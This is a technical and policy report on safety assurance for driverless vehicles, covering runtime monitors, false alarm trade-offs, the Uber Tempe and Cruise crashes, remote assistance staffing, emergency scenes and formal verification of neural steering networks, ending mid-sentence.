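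Their remedy requires the main system to submit a certificate with each proposed action, containing selected sensor readings as evidence that the action is safe. The sensor signs its readings cryptographically so that other software cannot alter them. The monitor only checks the certificate, which is much easier than finding the evidence. To justify driving straight on, for example, the main system submits lidar points from the lane ahead, each of which shows that a laser beam travelled that far unobstructed. The monitor checks that the points lie beyond the stopping distance, span the lane and leave no gap wide enough to hide an obstacle. The main system may leave out points reflected by snowflakes. If it also wrongly leaves out points reflected by a fallen branch, the monitor finds a gap and rejects the certificate.

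Chow and colleagues tested this monitor on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. The monitor accepted the certificate with the confetti and rejected it with the cables. It took 82 lines of code, against 2,231 for the software that prepared the certificate. At one setting, the check could rule out obstacles at least 90 centimetres wide at 96 metres, the stopping distance at 70 miles an hour, so it could rule out a car but not a motorcycle.

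Lane markings were harder to check. The monitor tested whether the proposed lane lines were parallel, correctly spaced and visible in the signed camera image. It rejected the certificate when paint had faded, and it also failed when queueing cars hid the lines. A sudden stop because of faded paint is as much a false alarm for the driver behind as a stop because of snow. Each check took about 0.18 seconds, which Chow and colleagues concede is too slow for production. A certificate also shows only that the lane is empty now, and a child on the pavement may still step out. Chow and colleagues suggest adding RSS rules to certificates, but this would bring back RSS's assumptions about other people.

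### What false alarms cost

The price of false alarms is easiest to see with invented but plausible numbers. An ADS produces one hazardous plan per 100,000 kilometres, and each would end in a crash if nothing intervened. A monitor catches 99 per cent of them. It also stops the vehicle for no reason once every 1,000 kilometres, and one false stop in a hundred leads to a rear-end crash. Over a million kilometres, the expected numbers are:

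| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes from hazardous plans | 10 | 0.1 |
| Rear-end crashes from false stops | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 10 | 10.1 |

The monitor prevents 9.9 crashes and causes 10, so the number of crashes hardly changes. It may still reduce harm if the rear-end crashes it causes are milder than the crashes it prevents. Catching 99.9 per cent of hazardous plans would only lower the total to 10.01, whereas reducing false stops to one per 10,000 kilometres would lower it to 1.1.

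Even one false stop per 1,000 kilometres is a demanding target. At 50 kilometres an hour, it means one false stop in 20 hours, or one in 1.4 million checks for a monitor that checks 20 times a second. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) describes a learned monitor that runs 20 times a second. It estimates the risk of a collision within three seconds from the messages that perception, prediction, planning and control exchange. After the monitor's initial training, a search program spends six hours generating simulated scenes, concentrating on areas where the monitor's predictions were worst, and retrains the monitor on them.

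Cheng and colleagues tested EvoEye on Baidu's Apollo in two simulated settings, a highway with cars cutting in and a junction without protected turns. They set one alarm threshold to flag about 5 per cent of safe moments and a stricter one to flag about 1 per cent. These are the shares of moments in the last three seconds before a collision that the monitor flagged:

| Setting and threshold | Before the extra training | After |
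|---|---|---|
| Highway, 5% | 49% | 56% |
| Highway, 1% | 25% | 32% |
| Junction, 5% | 65% | 75% |
| Junction, 1% | 25% | 48% |

For comparison, a simple time-to-collision rule at the 5 per cent threshold flagged 35 per cent at the junction and none on the highway. EvoEye's calculation takes 2.5 milliseconds. Before the extra training, EvoEye warned before all 25 highway collisions, with a median warning of 4.2 seconds, and before 98 of 99 junction collisions, with a median of 2.8 seconds.

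These warnings came with many false alarms. Flagging 5 per cent of safe moments at 20 checks a second means one false flag a second on average. Even when an alarm required three flagged moments in a row, EvoEye's reported precision on the highway implies that the alarm sounded in about 39 of the 50 runs without a collision. The scenes were unusually dangerous, so the rate in ordinary traffic would probably be lower, but it would have to fall enormously before such a monitor could reasonably be used to trigger emergency stops. It would be better suited to triggering a mild response such as easing off the throttle.

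### Mistakes that planner and monitor share

The 99 per cent catch rate in the calculation above applies to every hazardous plan alike. In practice, whatever misled the planner may also mislead the monitor. Let B be the share of hazards in which both fail for a common reason, and m the monitor's miss rate for the rest. The share of hazards that gets through is

(1 − B)·m + B

With m = 0.01 and B = 0.1, the monitor would miss 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.109 of hazardous plans, or 10.9 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Over a million kilometres, 1.09 of the ten hazardous plans would get through instead of 0.1. Even if the monitor caught all the other hazards, it would still miss 10 per cent, whereas halving B would reduce the share missed to about 6 per cent. EvoEye is exposed to this problem because it reads messages from Apollo's own perception system.

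Different sensors and algorithms can lower B, but diversity does not guarantee reliability. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a presentation of a paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, Foo notes that dividing development resources among diverse versions can raise or lower reliability. Sha argues that a simple and reliable core that protects the critical functions matters most.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) combines a monitor with a non-AI fallback. Several AI models interpret data from different sensors, and a "function monitor" compares the objects they report. The comparison covers only a zone around the vehicle that depends on speed, steering angle and braking distance, since disagreements about distant objects would cause needless alarms. When one model deviates too far, a voting component excludes it. The fallback groups lidar points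 into clusters and fits simple shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians.

The function monitor was tested in a German car park on a Volkswagen ID.3 driving towards a box with a picture of a car on it. The camera model classified the box as a truck, and the lidar model detected no vehicle. When the box entered the zone, the monitor detected the disagreement and triggered an emergency stop. Stopping was the sensible response because the car had only two models, so there was no majority to show which one was wrong. If both models had missed the box, the monitor would have found no disagreement.

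### Detecting an exit from the ODD

Tests of a monitor are evidence only for conditions similar to those tested, so the vehicle also has to detect when it is leaving its ODD. Uber's test vehicles in Arizona in 2018 could do this for only some conditions. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Uber limited testing there to mapped routes off the highway, speeds up to 45 miles an hour, and weather without heavy rain or snow. The software enforced the route limit by matching kerbs, signs and buildings against a detailed map, and the ADS would not engage outside the mapped area. Before the vehicle left that area, an alert told the human operator to take over, and if nobody did, the vehicle gradually slowed down. The operator was responsible for the weather limits.

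A vehicle without an operator needs software for those limits as well, and it can measure some conditions much better than others.

| Condition | What the vehicle can measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Satellite position; match between lidar and map | Road changes since the mapping |
| Rain, snow and fog | Rain sensor; reflections from drops; distance at which known landmarks appear | Weather around the next bend |
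| Grip | Wheel slip during braking or acceleration | Ice that the tyres have not reached |
| Sensor health | Self-tests; dirt on a lens | Slow loss of range that resembles an empty road |

A map lets the vehicle anticipate a geographic exit, but fog can arrive without notice. Suppose an ODD requires at least 100 metres of visibility, and the monitor estimates visibility from how far away it can detect mapped lampposts. A passing truck might hide them for a moment, so the monitor waits for two seconds of low readings before it declares an exit. At 20 metres per second, the car travels 40 metres in that time. The developer therefore has to set the alarm above 100 metres or ensure that the vehicle can still stop safely in conditions slightly worse than the ODD allows. Returning to normal driving should require a higher reading than the alarm level, or patchy fog will make the vehicle switch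 back and forth.

None of this covers conditions that nobody thought to list. Aslam and colleagues therefore added an "anomaly monitor", a neural network that flags scenes unlike the perception models' training data. In the car park it flagged a person lying on the ground, which triggered an emergency stop. After the team retrained the perception model on the recording, the model recognised the person in a second run and the monitor raised no alarm, so the main system was again responsible for braking. That recognition is a modest result, because the model had been trained on the same scene. The team reports no error rates for either monitor and has not yet validated the switch to the non-AI fallback.

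### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test vehicles struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was on a mapped route, the road was dry and the speed was within Uber's limit, so an ODD monitor would have had nothing to report. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's data:

| Seconds before impact | What the ADS did |
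|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Lidar classifications changed repeatedly between "other", vehicle and bicycle |
| 1.5 | The ADS saw an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | It predicted a bicycle in its path that it could no longer steer around, and began to suppress braking |
| 0.2 | Suppression ended; it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
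| 0.02 | The operator took the wheel at 39 miles an hour |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in plenty of time. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, and it often treated her as a stationary object outside the vehicle's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. A monitor that relied on the same predicted paths would have found no danger until the last moments.

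Uber's software then delayed braking for another second. It did this whenever it detected an emergency, to check the hazard and give the operator time to act. It defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a build-up of braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. No alert sounded when the delay began. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and was looking down until about a second before impact.

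After the delay, the software would apply maximum braking only if that could avoid the collision completely. Otherwise it would slow the car gradually, without using maximum braking to soften the impact. By a rough calculation, braking at 7 metres per second squared from the moment the delay began would have cut the impact speed from 39 to about 18 miles an hour. But Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up would have kept the impact speed near 35.

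The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, with a separate radar and camera, which switched off whenever Uber's ADS was engaged. Volvo and Uber said that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the brake module could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated its system's response to 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the results are a favourable estimate. The Volvo system would have begun braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software detected the emergency, so much of its advantage came from braking without delay.

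Uber could build in the delay only because it relied on the operator as the main safeguard in an emergency, and a driverless vehicle has no operator. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it cannot avoid a collision. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB the new version would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. This is Uber's own estimate, for a crash its engineers had already studied in detail.

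## Stopping safely, remote help and emergency scenes

Uber relied on a human operator to take over when its software could not handle a situation. A driverless vehicle has to bring itself to a minimal risk condition (MRC), and may then need help from someone hundreds of miles away before it can move again. Stopping is often right, but a stopped vehicle can block an ambulance or leave its passengers in a motorway lane. Moving to a stopping place is also risky. In San Francisco in 2023, a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along the street while pulling over.

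### Choosing where to stop

A vehicle may have to stop because of a collision, a fault, an exit from the ODD, a remote order to end automated driving, or a user's failure to take over when asked, according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of a paper the UK sent to a UN working group on 22 September 2026. The ADS then has to choose where to stop, and the best place depends on the road and on which parts of the vehicle still work.

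Suppose a robotaxi on a motorway loses its forward lidar. The simplest response is to brake to a stop in its lane, which needs little data from the remaining sensors. But a driver following at 30 metres per second, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, needs 120 metres to stop. If a bend hides the stationary robotaxi until that driver is 80 metres away, the driver will hit it at about 22 metres per second (49 miles an hour).

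Pulling onto the shoulder removes most of that danger, but the robotaxi has to cross other lanes to get there, and the shoulder may be occupied. The robotaxi could instead continue to an exit 800 metres ahead. At a reduced speed of 20 metres per second, it would spend another 40 seconds in traffic without the lidar. That may be acceptable if other sensors cover the same area, but it would be a poor choice if the brakes were failing.

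The new UN rules for driverless systems set out when a vehicle must reach an MRC, which they call a "mitigated risk condition", but leave the developer to decide how it gets there and where it ends up. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the accompanying guidance is that the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, perhaps with hazard lights flashing. The examples include stopping in lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot. The guidance explains the rules without adding obligations, so an authority has to examine how each ADS chooses where and how to stop.

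Reporting rules may miss bad stopping decisions. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on the UN reporting requirements, points out that manufacturers must report a vehicle's failure to reach a necessary minimal risk condition (MRC), but not an MRC reached in an unsafe place or conflicts with other road users on the way. A robotaxi that stopped across a fire station's exit could therefore count as a success.

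The UK's September paper also asked how to define an MRC, how to assess its risk, whether the automated driving feature should switch off afterwards, and what the vehicle must record and report. The answers could reasonably depend on why the vehicle stopped. A vehicle that stopped for fog may be able to continue once it clears, but one that has hit something should probably stay still until somebody has checked around and beneath it.

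### What a distant human can do

The industry uses many overlapping terms for remote staff. The UK sorted them into four categories in a paper of 5 October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. The first two columns below follow the paper's definitions, and the others show what each kind of work requires in practice.

| Category | What the person does | Network delay | Staffing | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
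| Remote termination | Disables ADS features until someone rescinds the order | A second or two is usually tolerable, because the vehicle carries out the stop | A few authorised people, always reachable | Can end automated driving, possibly for a whole fleet |
| Remote fleet management | Observes vehicles without driving them | Matters little | Grows with the fleet | None over the driving task |
| Remote assistance | Gives information while the ADS keeps driving | Tolerable if the ADS checks the advice against the current scene | Enough people for the busiest moments | Can advise; the ADS decides |
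| Remote driving | Performs the driving task | Tenths of a second matter | One person for each vehicle while it moves | Controls the vehicle |

Research cited by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no equivalent threshold for remote assistance. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, reported a typical one-way delay of 100 to 140 milliseconds and a worst case of 500. Motional reported 300 milliseconds from the vehicle to the agent and 80 from the agent to the vehicle. Over a link with these delays, a remote driver would see the road as it was 300 milliseconds earlier, and each command would take another 80 to arrive. In those 380 milliseconds, a car travels about five metres at 30 miles an hour and 1.7 metres at 10 miles an hour, not counting the driver's reaction time.

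These distances help explain why Tesla caps remote driving at 10 miles an hour. Tesla told Markey that staff may take direct control only as a last resort, and only once the car has stopped, so that they can move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

Waymo has a more limited tool for a vehicle stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road. It lets a specially trained agent prompt the vehicle to creep forward at 2 miles an hour with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo said in February 2026 that it had never used the tool outside training. The UK's categories don't settle whether such a prompt is assistance or driving, because the human decides that the vehicle should move and roughly where, but the vehicle carries out the movement.

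In remote assistance, the time an agent needs to understand the scene usually matters more than network delay. Waymo says advice takes "a matter of seconds" on average, during which the ADS keeps driving and usually resolves the query without help. The advice may be out of date when it arrives. All seven companies that Markey questioned said their vehicles would reject unsafe advice.

That claim is most convincing when the advice conflicts with something the sensors can detect, such as a cyclist who has just entered the suggested path. It is less convincing when the vehicle requested help because it could not interpret the scene. For example, if an agent wrongly answers that a stopped school bus is not loading children, the ADS may have no firm evidence to the contrary.

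### Staffing, and what happens when nobody answers

The companies' letters to Markey contain more about where remote staff work than about how busy they are.

| Operator | Location of remote staff | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | 12-hour shifts, day and night |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | A "relatively small number" of agents |
| Motional | Las Vegas | About 60 days of training |
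| Nuro | United States | Regular drug testing |
| Tesla | Austin, Texas, and Palo Alto, California | About 7.5 hours of active work per shift |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | About 70 agents on duty |
| Zoox | Several US centres | Fewer robotaxis made available if agents are too busy |

About half of Waymo's agents are in the Philippines and hold licences recognised there. Markey's office criticised this because road rules differ between countries. Waymo replied that it trains these agents in local American rules and reserves the most complex tasks for a US-based Event Response Team, which handles collisions, talks to police and arranges towing. Waymo also commissioned TÜV SÜD, a certification company, to audit its remote assistance, and says the auditors confirmed that its practices follow the industry's recommendations.

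Waymo refused to disclose how often its vehicles request help, arguing that the raw number is of little use for judging its ADS because the vehicle resolves most requests before an agent answers. That is a fair objection to using the number to measure driving skill, but a regulator could still use it to judge whether a company has enough staff, especially if the company also disclosed waiting times and the share of requests that ended without an answer.

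Markey (2026) asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, to investigate these operations. He accepted that remote staff may be an important backup but objected to the lack of oversight.

If the connection fails, the companies expect the vehicle to manage without remote help. Waymo's vehicles can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. Motional's come to a controlled stop, and field staff may go out to them. Markey's office objects that this assumes a vehicle can reach a safe place without the guidance it had requested. A vehicle that cannot determine how to pass a fire engine can usually still brake, but it may stop where the firefighters need to work.

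The first UN rules do not cover remote assistance or connectivity, which GlobalAutoRegs lists among topics for later work. The UK's October paper suggests agreeing on definitions first, then perhaps adding requirements for how an ADS must behave when expected remote support does not arrive.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

A fallback can itself cause harm if the vehicle's software misidentifies why the vehicle stopped. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman who was crossing the street against a red light, then fled. Local News Matters (2024), citing prosecutors, reported that the impact knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi.

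Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the causes. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that before the first collision the robotaxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the car that hit her. The robotaxi then ran over her and stopped. Its software classified the collision as a side impact, for which the planned response was to pull over to the outermost lane rather than make an emergency stop and stay where it was. The robotaxi did not detect that the woman was underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (six metres), causing severe injuries.

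Pulling over after a minor side impact often makes sense, because it clears the lane and gets the passengers out of traffic. But the choice depended on a classification that could be wrong, and one of the two possible mistakes was much more harmful than the other. Suppose dragging a trapped person is 1,000 times as bad as leaving the vehicle in its lane for a while. The ADS should then pull over only if the chance that someone is underneath is below one in 1,000. On a fast motorway, where staying put is more dangerous, it could accept a higher chance.

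An ordinary collision monitor might well have allowed the pull-over, because it checks whether the planned path is clear, and the road ahead can be clear while someone lies under the car. The vehicle needs a separate check before it moves again. Exponent's finding that the robotaxi had tracked the woman suggests a way to do this. If a pedestrian disappears from the sensors close to the bumper, the software should treat the person as possibly under the vehicle until it has evidence otherwise.

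How a self-driving vehicle should respond to a collision is still an open design question. Waymo told Markey in February 2026 that its ADS is designed to pull over when it detects a collision, whether or not remote staff have confirmed it. Acting without confirmation avoids a delay when the vehicle is exposed to traffic, but the onboard software must then recognise the collisions after which the vehicle should not move at all.

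Cruise then failed to give regulators a full account. On 3 October it shared a video with officials, including some at the mayor's office and NHTSA, according to Fortune (2024). The video showed the robotaxi pulling forward with the woman beneath it. But staff did not point this out, and transmission problems impeded or prevented regulators from seeing it, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, it said, Cruise had not disclosed the dragging when they met the morning after the crash.

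Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. The legal scholar Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that the firm's report contained nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. He also notes that, according to the firm's report, Cruise did mention the dragging in its 30-day report to NHTSA.

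An earlier report to NHTSA had left it out. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for incomplete reporting, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. Two months later, Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. The charge was providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise's admission weakens the law firm's more lenient conclusion. It also shows how much a regulator depends on the developer's honesty, because the developer holds the recordings that show what a fallback did.

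### When a whole fleet gets stuck

Plans for remote help work best when vehicles run into trouble at different times. A city-wide event can stop many of them at once, and San Francisco had two such events within eight months. News Anyway reports that a power cut in December 2025 stranded Waymo robotaxis and paralysed public transport. On 4 July 2026, a fireworks display drew more than 100,000 people to the waterfront. Waymo vehicles were already struggling with the growing traffic before the fireworks began, and they became stuck in the resulting gridlock, blocking traffic lanes and trapping shuttle buses carrying thousands of people.

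A power cut can overload remote staff as well as vehicles. The average number of busy agents equals the number of requests per minute multiplied by the minutes each request takes. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each request help once an hour, about eight agents would be busy on average if each request took half a minute. If traffic lights went dark across the city and each vehicle requested help every three minutes, the fleet would need about 167 agents. With only 70, it could handle 140 of the roughly 333 requests each minute, and vehicles would start waiting in the street.

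Those waiting vehicles may then block others, which may generate more requests. A second operations centre protects against the loss of the first, but it helps with a surge only if it has agents to spare. Better software helps more, for example by letting a vehicle treat a junction whose traffic lights are out as an all-way stop without requesting help. Crowds are harder to handle because a vehicle may have nowhere to go even if its software makes the right decision, so the operator would have to keep vehicles out of the area beforehand.

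Mayor Daniel Lurie cited both events in a letter to California's transportation secretary, in which he asked the state to make operators "prove it before you deploy it". He proposed that they demonstrate four abilities:

- clearing disabled vehicles quickly from active lanes
- changing routes during emergencies
- sharing live operational data with local agencies
- withstanding major surges in traffic and demand, as shown by testing

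A city could check the first two in a staged exercise and the third by inspecting the data feed. The surge test is harder to design because the result depends on the size of the surge. To be useful, it would have to include the remote staff and the mobile network, and should let the failures interact, because testing one vehicle at one dark junction would not show what happens when several hundred requests are queued.

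Lurie has little legal power over the vehicles, so he also backed a federal bill on their performance in emergencies. Waymo temporarily withdrew its cars from San Francisco's freeways after the July events because of concerns about performance. The company said that it appreciated the mayor's input and that its robotaxis had successfully served other large events, including World Cup matches.

### Emergency scenes

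At a fire or crash scene, stopping can be the wrong fallback even for a single vehicle. The vehicle may need to reverse, cross a solid line or follow a police officer's hand signals so that an ambulance can get through. Each of these departs from normal driving, and an ADS designed to be cautious may not do any of them.

NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, has noted both odd but annoying behaviour, such as vehicles stopping in lanes for long periods, and more serious problems, according to Autonomy Global's *Driving Autonomy, Defending Stability*. In a letter to developers of driverless systems on 8 July 2026, he described "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders, without naming any company (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA had documented vehicles driving into active emergency scenes and blocking ambulances and firefighters, and others failing to respond to flashing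 lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones.

Morrison called the problem a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". A developer who accepted that idea might treat each incident as an unlucky combination of circumstances. The term "functional insufficiency" echoes ISO 21448, under which a vehicle that drives past flares into a fire scene needs a better design even if every component passed its self-test.

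In the letter, NHTSA summoned developers to meetings by the end of July to present their solutions. The letter set no specific test and, according to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, specified no penalties, but NHTSA said it would use its enforcement powers against developers that failed to address significant safety concerns.

On 31 July, NHTSA invited comments on new voluntary guidance, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The proposed topics include interactions with emergency responders, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash. The comment period is due to run until 31 July 2027, although NHTSA plans to publish draft chapters separately. The agency is also preparing performance standards for automated vehicles.

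An opinion article in Streetsblog argues that such standards should test what a vehicle does when normal rules stop applying, and under what conditions a person with legitimate authority can override it. It also calls for remote staff to have defined powers, with their use logged and a quick way to withdraw them. Crash statistics cannot replace such tests, because a robotaxi can hold up an ambulance for three minutes without hitting another vehicle.

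The override would need careful limits, since anyone able to order a robotaxi out of an ambulance's way might also be able to order it into traffic. One design could let an officer request a movement while the ADS kept checking for people in the path. That would give some protection against a mistaken order, but if the ADS wrongly detected an obstacle in the smoke, the ambulance would still have to wait.

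## What can be verified about a learned driving policy

Monitors, backup controllers and remote staff exist because the driving policy will sometimes choose badly. A developer who could prove that the policy never chooses badly would need far fewer of these safeguards. Researchers can now prove some properties of neural networks that steer, but only for small networks and narrow sets of images. For larger networks, developers can try to detect unfamiliar scenes or read the reasons that some models give for their driving, but both provide weaker evidence than they first appear to.

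### Training without a specification

Most learned policies start with imitation. Engineers collect recordings of human driving and adjust the model's parameters until the paths it proposes are close to the ones people drove. In its simplest form, training looks for the parameters θ that minimise

Σ ‖π_θ(o_i) − a_i‖²

where o_i is what the sensors recorded at moment i, a_i is what the human did, and π_θ is the policy. Nothing in this formula mentions pedestrians or traffic lights. The model learns to stop at red lights because the drivers in the recordings did, and if they tended to roll through stop signs, it learns that too.

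In reinforcement learning, the model tries out actions, usually in simulation, and receives a numerical reward. Training favours actions that raise the total reward over time. A reward is closer to a specification than a set of recordings is, but it scores outcomes without specifying what to do in a particular scene, and the chosen numbers can have unintended consequences. If each metre of progress earns one point and a collision loses 1,000, a manoeuvre that gains 20 metres raises the expected reward even if it carries a 1 per cent risk of a collision.

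A vision-language-action model builds on a model trained on images and language. It outputs a path along with text that describes the scene or gives a reason for the manoeuvre. Recordings of driving don't contain reasons, so developers have to supply them. In one method, described in *XCoT-VLA* (2026), software works out what the vehicle did from three seconds before a given moment to six seconds after it. Several vision-language models then generate reasons that fit both the scene and the action, and the software keeps the most consistent one. The driving model therefore learns from explanations that other models generated from a record of what the driver did, and the driver may have had a different reason.

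An inspector can compare a line of conventional code with the requirement it implements, but a trained policy consists of numerical parameters. Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from the chip company Nvidia, has 10 billion of them, according to Yu, Feng and Elbaum's *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), and nobody can identify the ones that make it yield to pedestrians. Inspectors therefore have to examine which outputs the policy produces for which inputs.

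### How small errors grow

Good drivers stay near the middle of their lane, so recordings of them contain few examples of a car that has drifted. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, give a formula for how far a constant steering error δ (in radians) moves a car sideways in a time T:

y = v²·T²·δ / (2L)

Here v is the speed and L is the distance between the axles. The simulated car, a Tesla Model 3, travels at 20 miles an hour. If its steering is off by one degree, it is 23 centimetres off course after one second and 93 after two. It has 67 centimetres to spare on either side and uses that up in 1.7 seconds. As the car drifts, its camera records the road from positions and angles that are rare in the training data, so the next steering command may be worse than the last.

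The total effect of a policy's errors depends on whether it can recover from them. If it makes an error with probability ε at each of T steps and always recovers at once, the expected number of bad steps is εT. If it never recovers, the expected number is about εT²/2. A policy that makes ten decisions a second and errs once in 10,000 decisions would average 0.06 bad steps in a minute if it always recovers at once, and about 18 if it never does.

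Ghalan and colleagues used a standard remedy called dataset aggregation. The partly trained network drives the route, and whenever it drifts off course, an expert supplies the correction. Engineers add these corrections to the training data, retrain the network and repeat. The expert here was a simple path-following program that knew the route. No such program exists for real streets, and letting a car drift out of its lane is dangerous, so such data is much easier to get in simulation. The network also learns to recover only from the kinds of drift that occurred during training.

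### What a proof about a network covers

Formal verification of a neural network proves that its output has some property for every input in a defined set. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) contrasts this with a test, which checks a single input. The usual method, bound propagation, takes a range of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, a range that the output cannot leave.

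A toy network shows how to bound a policy's output over a range of inputs. It takes one number, the brightness b of an image, and outputs a steering angle in degrees. One neuron computes 2b − 1 and another computes 1 − b. Each replaces a negative result with zero, and the output is their sum. For any b between 0.4 and 0.6, the first neuron gives between 0 and 0.2 and the second between 0.4 and 0.6, so the angle must lie between 0.4 and 0.8 degrees. Testing only the two ends of the brightness range would give 0.6 degrees both times and miss the 0.5 in the middle.

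The true range is 0.5 to 0.6, so the bound is correct but loose. If the safe range were 0.45 to 0.7 degrees, this bound could not show whether the network was safe. The verifier can split the inputs into smaller ranges and bound each separately. Splitting the brightness range at 0.5 and 0.55 narrows the result to between 0.45 and 0.65, which is within the safe range and shows that the network is safe. In a large network, the number of pieces can grow exponentially, because verifying networks of this type is NP-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for NP-complete problems.

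Memory also limits verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed about 27 gigabytes to verify a network with one very wide hidden layer. Sharing the calculation between two processors halved the memory each needed, but in one deeper network it moved the bounds by more than 700 units, which left them correct but useless. A second way of sharing the calculation left the bounds unchanged but reduced peak memory by only 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks.

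An annual competition for verification tools gives an idea of the networks that researchers try to verify. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list the problems in the 2025 round, including these:

| Network | Parameters | Numbers that vary in the input | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a small drone | 275 | 6 | The drone stays stable |
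| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The label stays the same if each colour value changes by up to 1/255 |
| Image generator with a distance estimator | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | The estimated distance to a vehicle matches the one requested |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | The label stays the same if chosen pixels change slightly |

Research groups, including some of the competing teams, proposed these problems, and the tools did not necessarily solve them. Even the largest network has about one-seventieth as many parameters as Alpamayo.

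Another obstacle, besides size, is that a verifier needs the set of inputs in mathematical form, and nobody can write down "every image of a pedestrian" that way. A formula that separated all such images from all others would be a perfect pedestrian detector. Researchers usually take one image and allow each pixel to change by a small amount. This set is easy to define, but it doesn't include an image of the same pedestrian one step to the left, since moving her changes many pixels by a lot. Ghalan and colleagues point out that a set wide enough to include a night-time version of a daytime image would also include images that no camera could ever take.

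The image generator in the table offers a way around this. It draws a vehicle at a given distance, and four other numbers control the surroundings. Each problem limits these five numbers to small ranges. A proof then covers every picture the generator can draw within those ranges, but it does not cover vehicles that the generator never draws.

Ghalan and colleagues tried something similar for bad weather. They trained four small steering networks, with 5,152 to 101,888 neurons, in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. At each point on a route they captured a clear image and one in fog, at night or in low sun, then defined all the blends between the two:

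x(s) = x_clear + s·(x_condition − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1

The verifier had one unknown, s, instead of thousands of pixels. For every value of s, it bounded how far the steering could differ from its value in the clear image. The limit for a lasting error was 1.2 per cent of full steering, or 0.84 degrees, calculated from the drift formula and an error duration fitted on one of the two roads.

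The calculation found conditions in which the networks trained only on clear images failed, without anyone driving the route in those conditions. It also showed that checking only the captured conditions is not enough, because one network passed at those conditions although its worst case lay at a strength between them. Ghalan and colleagues call their evidence for failures between test cases preliminary. Their method checks each image separately, so trying ten strengths at each of 133 places on one road would take only 1,330 images. They give the figure as 10¹³³ combinations, but that counts complete drives.

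A more serious limitation is that an equal mix of a clear image and a foggy one looks different from real half-strength fog, which hides distant objects more than near ones. The networks also only steered, at a constant 20 miles an hour, and the arterial route left out its intersections. The results are useful evidence about lane-keeping in poor visibility, but they are far from a proof about a policy that drives in city traffic.

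It may be easier to prove something about the limits placed on a policy than about the policy itself. In *Safe AI for CPS* (2018), Fulton and Platzer described a learning program that could choose only actions approved by a monitor, which was derived from a machine-checked proof about a model of the car's motion. In their example, the car may accelerate only if it could still brake in time afterwards. The proof holds for any policy the program learns, without anyone examining the network, as long as the model matches the car's real motion. When a second monitor detects a mismatch, the program may choose any action and is rewarded for returning to conditions that fit the model.

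### Noticing an unfamiliar scene

If engineers cannot verify a policy for every scene, they can at least try to make the vehicle detect scenes unlike those it learned from. One way is to use an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately for the same task, and have a monitor raise an alarm when their planned paths diverge widely. But the networks usually learn from much the same recordings, so they can all make the same mistake without triggering the alarm.

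Feature distance uses the numbers inside one network. Engineers record the internal values z that the network produces for its training scenes, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and calculate

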